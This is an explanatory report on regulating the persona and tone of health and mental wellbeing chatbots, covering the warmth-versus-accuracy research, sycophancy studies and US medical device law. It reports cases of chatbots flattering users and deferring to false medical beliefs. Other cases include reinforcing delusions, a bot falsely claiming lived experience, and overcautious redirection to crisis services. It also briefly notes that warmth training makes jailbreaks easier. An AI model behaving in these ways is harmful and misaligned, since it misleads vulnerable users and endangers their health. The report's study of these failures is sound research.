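# Regulating the persona and tone of health and mental wellbeing chatbots

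## What are a chatbot's persona and tone, and who could regulate them?

Health and wellbeing chatbots are programs that answer questions about symptoms, medicines, mood or habits in ordinary conversation. Each has a persona, which is the identity it presents through a name, a role, a character and sometimes claimed qualifications. Each also has a tone, which is the manner of its replies (warm, neutral, confident, reassuring) rather than the facts in them. Makers choose both, and both can affect whether a user comes away with a correct and safe answer. Governments have long regulated the accuracy of medical products and the dose of a drug, but it is much less clear whether they regulate conversational style in a similar way.

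The chatbot Tessa is an early example of what can go wrong. The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a nonprofit, was promoting it as a resource for people with eating disorders while closing a helpline it had run for more than 20 years. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried Tessa. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), she asked how it supported people with eating disorders and got a list that included "healthy eating habits". When she asked for details, Tessa recommended losing one to two pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and running a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May 2023, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent the association screenshots.

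Maxwell acknowledged that the advice, which resembled what Weight Watchers had given her when she was ten, might sound benign to most people. But a focus on weight loss makes an eating disorder worse, and this advice was given in the name of a charity for people with eating disorders.

Tessa was originally rule-based, meaning it could return only replies that people had written in advance. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University who helped lead the team that built it, tested that version. Her team chose the design because it thought AI was not ready for patients with eating disorders. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, software that composes new text. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass never told NEDA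 about it and that NEDA would have refused. In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, she described an arrangement with "zero opportunity for generative programming".

Using a script did not guarantee a suitable tone either. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who directs another eating disorders charity, had captured replies from Tessa that urged her to swap chips for a "healthy" snack and ended brightly with "Think you can do that?" Rauws attributed the wording to the pre-written script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team wrote it. The organisations behind Tessa disagreed about who had written its replies and who had approved the software that later generated them.

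### How a chatbot acquires a persona and a tone

Developers write a scripted chatbot's persona and tone into its replies. ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist, matched keywords in the user's typing to canned replies. This method is crude, but *AI Chatbots as Companions* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) points out that it gives developers more control over the responses. A large language model, which powers ChatGPT and most other recent chatbots, generates a new reply each time. Its persona and tone come from several stages of training and instruction.

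In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Predicting dialogue and fiction well requires imitating many sorts of speaker. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, call these imitated characters personas. They argue that later training mostly selects and refines one character, the helpful "Assistant". If they are right, persona and accuracy are hard to separate. They say that training a model on wrong answers to medical questions can make it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects too, because a malicious character would give wrong answers. They are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the theory explains.

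Developers then fine-tune the model, using example conversations to adjust it towards similar replies. Some of this work, which specialists call character training, targets the model's manner. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same theory, mentions that the company trains Claude to respond "warmly and empathetically". The RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* (2026), part of a course on how developers train language models, describes character training as largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026, so an outside regulator would have little to read about it.

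In the next stage of training, people or automated graders score the model's answers, and the model learns to produce more answers like those that score highly. People tend to like being agreed with, so this stage can lead to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra training signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the resulting model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company believes that the clicks, along with other changes in the same update, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

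Finally, the operator, whoever runs the product, writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A few sentences can give a general model a name, a job and a bedside manner. A new system prompt also takes effect quickly. OpenAI used one to reduce the April 2025 problem on a Sunday night, while restoring the older model began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

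*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) offers a way to measure how strongly a model expresses a given persona under a particular system prompt and in a particular situation. Each of the model's possible replies is scored for the persona, and the scores are averaged, weighted by how likely the model is to produce each reply. A model can score low under its ordinary Assistant prompt and high under a prompt that asks for the persona, so testing the model alone may reveal little about an app that another company builds on it.

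Users can also adjust a chatbot's tone. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users choose a personality, such as Professional, Friendly, Candid or Cynical, and states that the choice affects only how ChatGPT communicates, not its abilities or safety rules. Since December 2025 users have also been able to set warmth and enthusiasm to more, less or default, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025). But the choice of personality can also change the content of an answer. OpenAI's sample questions include a harmless example, in which someone who has waited an hour for a reply to a message wonders if they are overthinking it. The Friendly answer begins "Probably", while the Efficient answer is that nobody can conclude anything without more data.

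### One question, three replies

To illustrate the difference, suppose a user writes that they have felt well for a month on sertraline, a common antidepressant, and asks whether they can stop taking it.

| Voice | Reply |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Don't stop suddenly. Stopping all at once can cause dizziness, nausea and irritability, and the depression can come back. Ask your prescriber about lowering the dose in steps when the time is right. |
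| Warm, same facts | A whole month of feeling well is lovely news. Please don't stop all at once, though: that can bring on dizziness, nausea and irritability, and the depression can come back. When the time is right, your prescriber can help you lower the dose in steps. |
| Warm, facts slipped | A whole month of feeling well is lovely news, and you know yourself better than anyone. If you feel ready to stop, trust that. You might be a bit dizzy for a day or two, but you've got this. |

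The neutral reply and the first warm one have the same medical content. The last reply encourages the user to stop, describes withdrawal as a day or two of dizziness when it can last for weeks, and omits both the risk of relapse and the prescriber. The user was probably hoping for this reply. Someone who saw only this version would have no reason to suspect it, since it opens with the same words as the safe warm reply. Experiments have found that warmth can make such errors more common.

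### Who uses these products, and what kinds there are

Many people already bring questions like this to chatbots. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in a *Science & Tech Spotlight* published on 20 November 2026 (GAO-27-109184) that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used an AI chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), based on a survey of 1,009 young people by the research organisation RAND, puts the share at 19.2%, or about 8.2 million people. That was up from 13.1% a year earlier and almost level with the 19.8% who had received professional counselling. Of those who used chatbots this way, 63% had told nobody.

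RAND also found that 92% of these users rated the advice somewhat or very helpful, but its researchers caution that the rating may reflect flattery more than quality. If a pleasing tone raises satisfaction whether or not the advice is sound, regulators cannot treat satisfaction scores as evidence of safety. Adults also use chatbots for this purpose. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* reports that 22% of over-18s have used them for mental health advice, compared with 13% of under-18s.

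The products they use fall into four groups, which the law treats differently.

General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions on almost any subject. They were not designed as therapists, and GAO reports that experts have warned they can be dangerous in that role.

Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, aim to sustain a social or emotional relationship, and their persona is most of the product. Legal definitions vary. One bill in Congress, the CHAT Act, would cover software whose primary purpose is simulating "emotional interaction, friendship, companionship, or therapeutic communication", which includes much of what other laws might call therapy. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a report for two consumer groups, reproduces messages from a "therapist" chatbot that include "You can trust me" and the false claim "I've lived pieces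 of this too".

Wellness apps offer things like breathing exercises, mood tracking or education about mental health. US regulators define a general wellness product as a low-risk product for healthy living that makes no claim to treat a disease, and in practice the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) leaves such products alone. Companies often market wellness apps as more than this. WUSF's *Your new therapist* (2026) describes a wave of chatbots marketed as therapy apps despite little evidence that they work. One enthusiast in the story, Vince Lahey of Arizona, shares more secrets with chatbots than with a therapist, even though they sometimes berate him.

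Medical devices are products whose makers intend them to diagnose or treat a condition, and software can qualify. GAO reports that, as of November 2026, the FDA had authorised no mental health chatbots as medical devices. Two companies have advertised an FDA designation that speeds up review, but the designation does not guarantee approval.

Legal categories don't reliably match a product's risks, because the category depends heavily on what the maker intends, while the risks depend on how people use the product. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* makes this objection, noting that language models "regularly function as mental health tools". In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that technology firms were trying to word state rules so that some of their key products would fall outside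 them.

### What a rule can target, and who can enforce it

A rule about persona or tone can aim at any of four things.

- Identity claims: whether a chatbot may present itself as a therapist, a nurse or a human being. The National Academy of Medicine notes that some have represented themselves as licensed nurses and therapists.
- Disclosure: what the maker must tell users, typically that they are dealing with software and that the software is not a clinician. The Congressional Research Service lists bills of this kind.
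- Behaviour towards an emotional user: what happens when someone is distressed, attached or at risk. Links to crisis services and prompts to take a break belong here, and so would limits on flattery.
- Accuracy under different tones: whether the answers stay correct when the voice turns warm or the user becomes upset. A check of this is a tone-accuracy test.

Most of these rules would not prevent the bad sertraline reply. It doesn't claim to come from a doctor, and an "I am an AI" notice above it would be true but wouldn't change the advice. The user is cheerful, so nothing would trigger a crisis protocol. Only a rule about accuracy, or perhaps an unusually strict rule against flattery, would prohibit the reply. Much the same is true of Tessa, since Maxwell knew she was typing to a chatbot.

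Legislatures have moved quickly all the same. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) counts around 100 state chatbot bills in 2026, of which 16 became law. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey on a wellness app maker's website, lists eighteen statutes in sixteen states as of 25 October. Enforcement falls to bodies with quite different powers:

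- A device regulator such as the FDA can demand evidence before a product goes on sale, attach conditions to its sale and act against unsafe products afterwards.
- A professional licensing board can pursue those who practise or advertise therapy without a licence, where state law gives it that power.
- A consumer protection agency such as the Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims and omissions, even if nobody has suffered physical harm.
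- A court can award damages to an injured user, order a company to change its conduct, and strike down a rule that oversteps the government's powers.

Of these, only the device regulator routinely asks for test results in advance. This limits oversight, because a slip like the one in the sertraline example can be found only by comparing many answers to the same question.

"Safety property" here means something a maker must specify, test, keep within limits and monitor. A drug's dose is one example. The manufacturer states it on the label, tests it in trials, holds each tablet to a tolerance and collects reports of adverse reactions. To treat tone this way, a maker would specify a range for how warm or agreeable a chatbot should be, test whether its answers stay reliable across that range, refuse to release a version that fails, and monitor the chatbot after release. A maker that offered a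 "more" option for warmth would need evidence for that option as well as for the default. Tone is harder to measure than a dose, though, and GAO, which calls the settings for agreeableness "critical", also warns that there is no universal off switch for sycophancy.

OpenAI's account of April 2025 describes a model launched with only part of this in place. The company had a specification, in that its published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, but its release checks included no test for it. Some expert testers felt that the new model was slightly off, but trial users liked it and no rule obliged the company to stop, so it launched the model. Monitoring caught the problem within days. OpenAI then promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch, as it does other safety risks, but no regulator enforced that promise.

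## Does a warmer tone make a chatbot less accurate or less safe?

Three researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute trained five language models to sound warmer and found that the models made more mistakes than before. They first reported this in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). *Nature* published a fuller version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), in April 2026. Critics have since disputed how much of the increase in mistakes warmth itself caused.

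### Five models trained to be warm

The five models were 2024 versions of Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team built the training data from 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite every reply with more empathy, more validation and more informal language, and instructed it to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. The researchers compared 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals, then fine-tuned each model on the warmer replies. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models seemed warmer.

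Each model then answered 500 general trivia questions, 500 on common misconceptions, 125 on conspiracy theories and 500 from medical licensing exams, all with checkable answers. The team reworded the medical questions as if a relative were asking ("My brother, a 15-year-old...") and let the models reply in free text. GPT-4o graded the replies, and the team checked a sample of its grades against human judgments.

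Before the warmth training, the models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Afterwards, the error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions (roughly one extra wrong answer for every twelve questions), 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.43 points, or about 60% more errors than before. The rise of 10 to 30 points quoted in the paper's abstract is well above these averages, so 7.43 is the better guide to the typical effect.

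The project's web page (2026), which has the same title as the *Nature* article, gives a health example. When asked whether coughing can prevent a heart attack, most models call the idea a hoax, but a warmer model might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response" to one.

The team also added a personal sentence to each question. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between warm and original models widened from 7.43 points to 11.9. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and the gap narrowed to 5.24 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Both kinds of model made more errors when the user stated a wrong answer ("I think the answer is London"), but the warm ones made 11 points more than the originals, and 12.1 points more if the user was also emotional. A health chatbot user who feels low and hopes to hear that they can stop a medicine is in much the same position.

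### Warmth or retraining?

Retraining a model on almost any new material can damage its existing abilities. If retraining alone had harmed the five models, the same errors would have appeared whatever the tone of the new replies. A before-and-after comparison cannot show whether the retraining itself or the warmer tone caused the errors, so the conclusion depends on the controls.

Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the models (Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the conditions tested. The 2025 version had this control for only two models, and the *Nature* version added GPT-4o. The GPT-4o comparison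 is a little weaker because OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not allow identical settings and the team used a lower learning rate for the cold version.

Other checks supported the same conclusion. Scores on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics held up, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.43 points to 6.99. The researchers also tried requesting warmth in the system prompt instead of fine-tuning the models. Accuracy still fell, by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b when the user stated a false belief, though the effect was smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning.

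Comparing warm models with cold ones may not fully isolate the effect of warmth, because a terse, direct style might itself protect accuracy. Retraining with no change of tone is a cleaner comparison. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) made that comparison on three small models in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the Oxford training set at about ten times its original size, with 15,870 conversations, and trained one version of each model on the original replies and another on warm rewrites. They also trained the models on warm replies to 4,803 examples from tasks resembling the tests.

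The table gives some of their results as scores out of 100. The honesty test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the answers it gives without pressure.

| Model and test | Before retraining | Original replies | Warm replies | Warm replies, matched tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, medical exam questions | 59 | 57 | 56 | 59 |
| Qwen, medical exam questions | 66 | 63 | 62 | 68 |
| DeepSeek, medical exam questions | 68 | 58 | 59 | 66 |
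| Llama, honesty | 50 | 34 | 42 | 27 |
| Qwen, honesty | 31 | 63 | 65 | 22 |
| DeepSeek, honesty | 68 | 42 | 57 | 55 |

On the medical questions, retraining on the original replies lowered scores about as much as retraining on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the loss came from the mismatch between chatty training data and exam-like tests. When the training tasks matched the tests, warm models stayed within two points of their original medical scores.

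Warm training on matched tasks did, however, lower honesty in all three models, by 23, 9 and 13 points. The team also trained models on the same matched prompts but varied the tone by subject, using a direct tone for mathematics, a professional one for medicine and a warm one for emotional support. These models scored higher on honesty than the uniformly warm ones in every case, which suggests that applying warmth everywhere makes models less honest.

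The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Shi and colleagues scored the medical exam questions as multiple choice, so a model could not soften or omit a warning, and scores on the Oxford team's own multiple-choice test also barely changed. Retraining of any kind may also harm small models more, as it did Llama-8b in the Oxford study. The critics' prompt experiments, which involved no retraining, still point to warmth as a partial cause. Under the Oxford warmth instructions, Llama's score on a medical reasoning test fell from 43 to 22 and GPT-4o-mini's trivia score fell from 73 to 62, though Llama's mathematics score oddly rose from 39 to 65.

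Shi and colleagues also put 1,664 questions inside sad, angry, happy or desperate messages. Medical reasoning got worse in five of the six model versions, but honesty improved in all six. The largest fall in medical reasoning, from 43 to 29, was in a Llama model with no warmth training, which sometimes directed the user to crisis services instead of answering. So a model can give an upset user a worse answer by being too cautious as well as by being too agreeable.

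Researchers disagree about whether warmth also weakens a model's refusals. The Oxford team found that warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training makes it easier to jailbreak models, meaning to word requests so that they get around the safety rules. They too ask whether the make-up of the training data is responsible.

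### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT users. Changes to the training signals had caused the flattery, so a product can become more agreeable without anyone asking for more warmth.

The model's name stayed the same throughout, so someone who had tested ChatGPT's health answers in March would have had little reason to test them again in late April. Results for the August 2024 version that the Oxford team retrained would not have covered the update either. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the withdrawal as a sign that the trade-off affects real products. The withdrawal supports their concern more than their figures, because OpenAI had changed several things at once. The lesson for anyone overseeing a health chatbot is that a test at launch covers only the version tested.

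### Giving way on medical questions

Models already defer to users on medical questions without any added warmth. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models to explain why a drug was safer than the same drug under another name, such as why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen. The models could match the two names when asked, yet GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests and Llama3-8B with 47. Llama3-70B did best, refusing 21.

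Fairly simple measures helped. When the prompt allowed GPT-4 and GPT-4o to refuse and reminded them to check the drug names first, they refused and gave the right reason in 94% of cases. Fine-tuning on 300 examples raised GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate on a separate set of cancer drugs from 12% to 100%, but the model then complied with only 15 of 20 sensible requests.

Real users often argue back, so more recent tests run over several turns. In *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) wrote 600 dialogues in which a user presses an unsafe belief over five messages, citing personal experience, then friends, then articles, and finally demanding agreement. Across 20 model configurations, unsafe agreement rose from 5.9% of replies at the first message to 58.5% at the second and 75.7% at the last. Models did worst when users played down symptoms that called for medical care. Giving the model a named persona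 made little difference (58.0% of replies were unsafe without it and 57.3% with it), but an explicit instruction against sycophancy lowered the figure to 43.9%.

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports far lower rates from 1.2 million trials on five models whose weights anyone can download. Models that had answered correctly switched to the user's false claim in 6.99% of trials. When the false claim was in the opening question instead, the rate was 2.53%. When the user claimed to be a physician, the odds of a switch were 2.62 times those for a layperson.

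Both studies tested one of the same models, GPT-OSS-120B. It agreed unsafely in 34.9% of replies in Joy and Farhan's study and gave way in 0.41% of multi-turn trials in Ping and colleagues' study. Differences in design explain much of the gap. Ping's team challenged a model once, on factual questions from US government health sites. Joy and Farhan pushed four times and counted a reply as unsafe if it supported the belief at all, even with caveats. GPT-OSS-120B also graded the replies in Ping's study, including its own. A sycophancy rate therefore means very little without details of the test, and a regulator who wanted to base a pass mark on such experiments would first have to settle how the test is run and graded.

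Newer models do better on some measures. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 diagnostic cases, then had a simulated patient insist three times on a wrong diagnosis without adding any new symptoms. When the wrong diagnosis was plausible, models adopted it in 32.1% of conversations on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 10.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%; these were then the free versions of the two most widely used assistants. When simulated patients claimed a disease that the researchers had invented, Gemma-3-27B accepted it in half of conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none.

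Both newer models still lost about 12 points of accuracy on the exam-style cases when patients pressed a plausible wrong diagnosis. They often switched to a diagnosis that was neither their own first answer nor the patient's. Across all nine models, the leading diagnosis changed in 65% of conversations where the patient only expressed mild doubt, without suggesting another diagnosis. A test that measured only agreement with the patient would miss most of these changes.

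None of these studies varied how warm the chatbot sounded. They measure a weakness that warmth may worsen, and it would be a mistake to attribute all of these errors to tone.

### Delusions, suicidal thoughts and dependence

In therapy, agreeing with the client can be a mistake. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten clinical guidelines and manuals from the US and UK to find out what good therapy requires. The researchers then tested how models, including GPT-4o, responded to signs of delusions, suicidal thoughts, hallucinations and mania when given a summary of the guidelines. The models expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions and answered some critical situations inappropriately. They also encouraged delusional thinking, which the researchers attributed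 to sycophancy. Larger and newer models, as of April 2025, had the same faults.

Several teams have since built tests specifically for delusions. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduced one with 16 scenarios of 12 turns each. In each scenario, a simulated user's beliefs escalate, and graders score whether the model confirms the delusion, enables harm or offers help. *DelusionEval* (2026) describes another test, by Paech, in which every model reinforced delusions to some degree. It also notes that these earlier tests used simulated conversations rather than real ones. According to *Lost in Delusion* (2026), previous work had not separated users' delusions from their distress. The distinction matters for tone because warmth may be an appropriate response to the distress but not to the delusion.

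The evidence on dependence is thinner. Moore and colleagues summarise interviews in which users valued a chatbot's "unconditional positive regard" but found it almost addictive and spent too long with the bots. A separate analysis of posts about Replika described over-reliance. Interviews and forum posts can show that dependence happens, but not how common it is or whether an agreeable tone causes it. A 2026 *Science* article by Myra Cheng and others makes a causal claim in its title, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

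Warning users about sycophancy may not help much. Manoranjan and colleagues cite recent work in which such warnings changed how users saw the AI but not how much it influenced them. If that finding holds up, rules that rely on disclosure are less likely to work.

### The case for warmth

A cold chatbot has drawbacks too. Nine of the ten documents that Moore and colleagues reviewed stress the therapeutic alliance, the working relationship between therapist and client, and eight stress emotional intelligence or empathy. Seven also recommend redirecting the client, for instance by challenging mistaken thinking. Good therapists are expected to be both warm and willing to redirect clients, so a rule that only reduced warmth would remove something that clinicians regard as part of the treatment.

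Empathy also matters in general medicine. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) cites studies in which empathetic communication made patients more satisfied with their care and more likely to follow medical advice. It also reports that AI invented medical details when it wrote empathetic replies from scratch, but when it edited a physician's reply, it kept the recommendation and added an acknowledgement of how the patient felt. Most consumer chatbots can't use this method because they have no physician to write the first reply.

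The strongest evidence that a chatbot can help patients is a 2025 trial of Therabot, a language model that Heinz and colleagues fine-tuned on curated mental health dialogues. They randomly assigned people to use it for four weeks or to join a waiting list. According to Moore and colleagues, Therabot reduced the symptoms of a few common conditions more than waiting did. Random assignment makes this much better evidence than user ratings or testimonials.

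Moore and colleagues are nonetheless sceptical of the trial. Its organisers excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. A second model watched for crises, and clinicians reviewed every message Therabot sent and corrected false medical advice. The trial therefore tested a closely supervised service, which is very different from an app that someone uses alone. The comparison with a waiting list also cannot show whether the benefit came from warmth, the therapeutic exercises or just regular attention.

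Current models can be both supportive and accurate, at least some of the time. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) scored eight of them separately for sycophancy and for coldness, meaning a failure to acknowledge what the user had shared. It used 500 ten-turn scenarios across six subject areas, one of which included health. Under an ordinary prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the relevant scenarios. All except Grok 4.6, the least sycophantic, were rarely cold.

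An instruction to put accuracy first cut GPT-6-Astra's sycophancy from 27.4% to 3.1%, but raised its coldness failures from 0.9% to 15.5% and Gemini's from 5.5% to 41.8%. The researchers then asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth in a new prompt, which they tested on four models. Sycophancy fell by roughly half or more in each, to 8.2% for GPT-6-Astra, and coldness failures stayed at or below their original level. The researchers tuned this prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Still, the results show that much of the trade-off comes from how a developer asks for warmth or accuracy.

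### Cause, size and clinical harm

The best evidence on whether warmth causes errors comes from experiments that changed only the system prompt and kept the model the same. Both the Oxford team and its critics saw accuracy fall in some models, but the effects were inconsistent. Asking for warmth everywhere can therefore cause errors, but it doesn't have to. We still don't know how much of the damage after fine-tuning is due to warmth. Finding out would require testing larger models against a control with unaltered replies, and scoring free-text answers to both sad and neutral users. Neither team has combined these conditions.

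The Oxford figures of about 7 points on average and 12 with a sad user come from models released in 2024. The 2026 studies show that newer models vary a great deal in sycophancy, but they do not measure how much extra warmth reduces those models' medical accuracy. A company that releases a warm health chatbot today would have to test its own product, because it cannot assume that the Oxford figures still apply or that the effect is now zero.

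The error rates above are only indirect evidence of clinical harm, because they come from exam questions, simulated patients and scripted conversations. A wrong answer leads to harm only if a person believes it and acts on it, and nobody else catches the mistake in time. Manoranjan and colleagues recount one case in which this seems to have happened. In 2025 Joe Riley, an elderly man with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, became convinced through an AI chatbot that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make him worse. He refused the treatment, even after his son obtained opinions from two doctors who had written a study that the chatbot misdescribed. He relented too late and died of the cancer.

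Plaintiffs suing over agreeable chatbots allege other harms. These cases make the danger credible, but they cannot show how often it happens or whether a more neutral voice would have changed Riley's mind. The Therabot trial followed real patients but did not compare tones, while the tone experiments did not follow patients. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to randomly assign people to warm and neutral versions of the same chatbot and record what they do next.

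## When does US medical device law apply to the way a chatbot talks?

Whether US device law applies to a chatbot depends on the purpose its maker gives it, and hardly ever on how it talks. The FDA would normally ignore a chatbot with a warm tone that is sold for relaxation. If the company wanted to sell the same chatbot as a treatment for depression, the agency would normally want a clinical trial first.

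### From intended use to special controls

To decide whether a product is a device, the FDA first looks at its intended use. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), a briefing for outside advisers, explains that intended use means the maker's "objective intent". Evidence of that intent includes the maker's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution, so a disclaimer in small print is only one piece of evidence.

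In 2016 Congress excluded from the legal definition of a device any software intended "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and unrelated to disease. At a public meeting in November 2025, FDA psychiatrist Gioia Guerrieri gave the example of an app that sends daily motivational tips to reduce stress (FDA transcript, *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2025). Such an app is not a device, so the FDA cannot regulate it as one, whatever its tone.

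Other software does meet the definition, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the requirements because it considers the risk low, a practice lawyers call enforcement discretion. Guerrieri's example was an app that offers people with an anxiety disorder a "skill of the day" to use when they feel anxious. Another example, from the briefing, is software that gives motivational guidance to people recovering from addiction. Such guidance consists largely of encouragement, so the FDA already treats an encouraging voice as low risk in simple tools. It is unclear whether the FDA would treat a chatbot that composes its own encouragement the same way.

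Software that passes these points without an exemption goes into one of three classes. Class I covers the lowest risks and usually needs no review before sale. Class II covers moderate risks and Class III the highest. There are three main routes to market:

- Premarket approval, for high-risk devices, requires the maker to prove safety and effectiveness independently of any earlier product.
- A 510(k) notification requires the maker to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale.
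- A De Novo request is for a low- or moderate-risk device with no such predecessor.

A De Novo decision can affect other products, because it can create a new device type with its own special controls, which are the requirements the FDA attaches to that type. For example, the agency's 2021 regulation for autism diagnosis aids came from its review of a single product, Canvas Dx. The FDA's Pamela Scott told the meeting that the special controls for existing therapy apps are software testing, hazard analysis, labelling and clinical data, typically from a double-blind randomised trial. None of those apps used AI, and she said that generative AI might need further controls.

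### The January 2026 wellness guidance

Most makers of wellbeing chatbots want to avoid medical device regulation, and the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) explains how they can. This guidance, issued on 6 January, replaced a 2019 version and is not legally binding. It covers low-risk products that have only a wellness purpose.

A maker can claim that its product promotes relaxation, manages stress, improves sleep or boosts self-esteem. The maker can also name a chronic condition if the link between that condition and a healthy lifestyle is well accepted and the claim is modestly worded. One of the FDA's examples is software that tracks sleep, work and exercise, which "may help living well with anxiety". A claim that the product helps treat an anxiety disorder would take it outside the policy.

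The FDA's test for low risk suits physical devices better than conversation, and none of the nine worked examples is a chatbot. A product fails if it pierces the skin, is an implant, or uses technology that poses risks to people without specific controls, "such as risks from lasers or radiation exposure". Examples of products that fail include sunlamps, implants and a brain stimulator. In another example, the FDA acknowledges that an exercise tracker may be inaccurate but still counts it as low risk, because the maker makes no claim about disease.

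A maker could read these questions as clearing any chatbot, including one that endorses a user's delusions, but the FDA would have grounds to disagree. The guidance gives lasers and radiation only as examples of dangerous technology, and it recommends considering whether the agency already regulates products of the same type. The FDA does regulate software that delivers behavioural therapy. The guidance also warns that falling under the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

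Part of the new text goes beyond advertising and disqualifies products whose user interface or functionality includes references to specific diseases or guidance meant to direct treatment. All the replies about stopping sertraline in the earlier example, careful or careless, would seem to fail this test because they advise on treatment. But it is uncertain how far the passage applies to a chatbot's replies. It follows a discussion of wearables that estimate things like blood pressure, and taken literally, it would conflict with the FDA's own example about living with anxiety.

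### One chatbot, two advertisements

A hypothetical chatbot called Robin has a gentle, reassuring voice, talks through people's worries and suggests exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. Its maker advertises it first for stress and later for depression, without changing the model or the system prompt.

| Step | "Robin helps you unwind and manage stress" | "Robin treats depression" |
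|---|---|---|
| Intended use | General wellness | Treatment of a disease |
| Healthy-lifestyle exclusion | Probably applies | Does not apply |
| Enforcement discretion | Not needed if the exclusion applies | Unlikely, because the FDA reviews apps that deliver therapy for psychiatric disorders |
| Class | None | Probably Class II |
| Route to market | None | De Novo, or 510(k) if the FDA accepts an existing therapy app as equivalent |
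| Special controls | None | Software testing, hazard analysis, labelling and a clinical trial, perhaps with additions for generative AI |

Suppose Robin tells a cheerful user to trust their instincts and stop taking sertraline. This advice is equally dangerous under either advertisement, but only a company that advertised Robin as a depression treatment would have had to analyse such hazards before selling it.

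A chatbot's persona can bring it under device law even if its advertising does not. If the stress version of Robin introduces itself as "your therapist" and offers to work on "your depression", the FDA could treat those statements, and the design behind them, as evidence that the company intends to provide treatment. A warm tone alone probably wouldn't be enough, because it suits a relaxation product as well as a therapy product.

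Data & Society argues that many developers describe their chatbots as wellness or companionship tools to avoid device rules. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association similarly complained to the FDA's advisers of a "gray space" of products that companies market for one purpose and people use for another. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, added that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. That change in a user's condition would not change the product's legal category.

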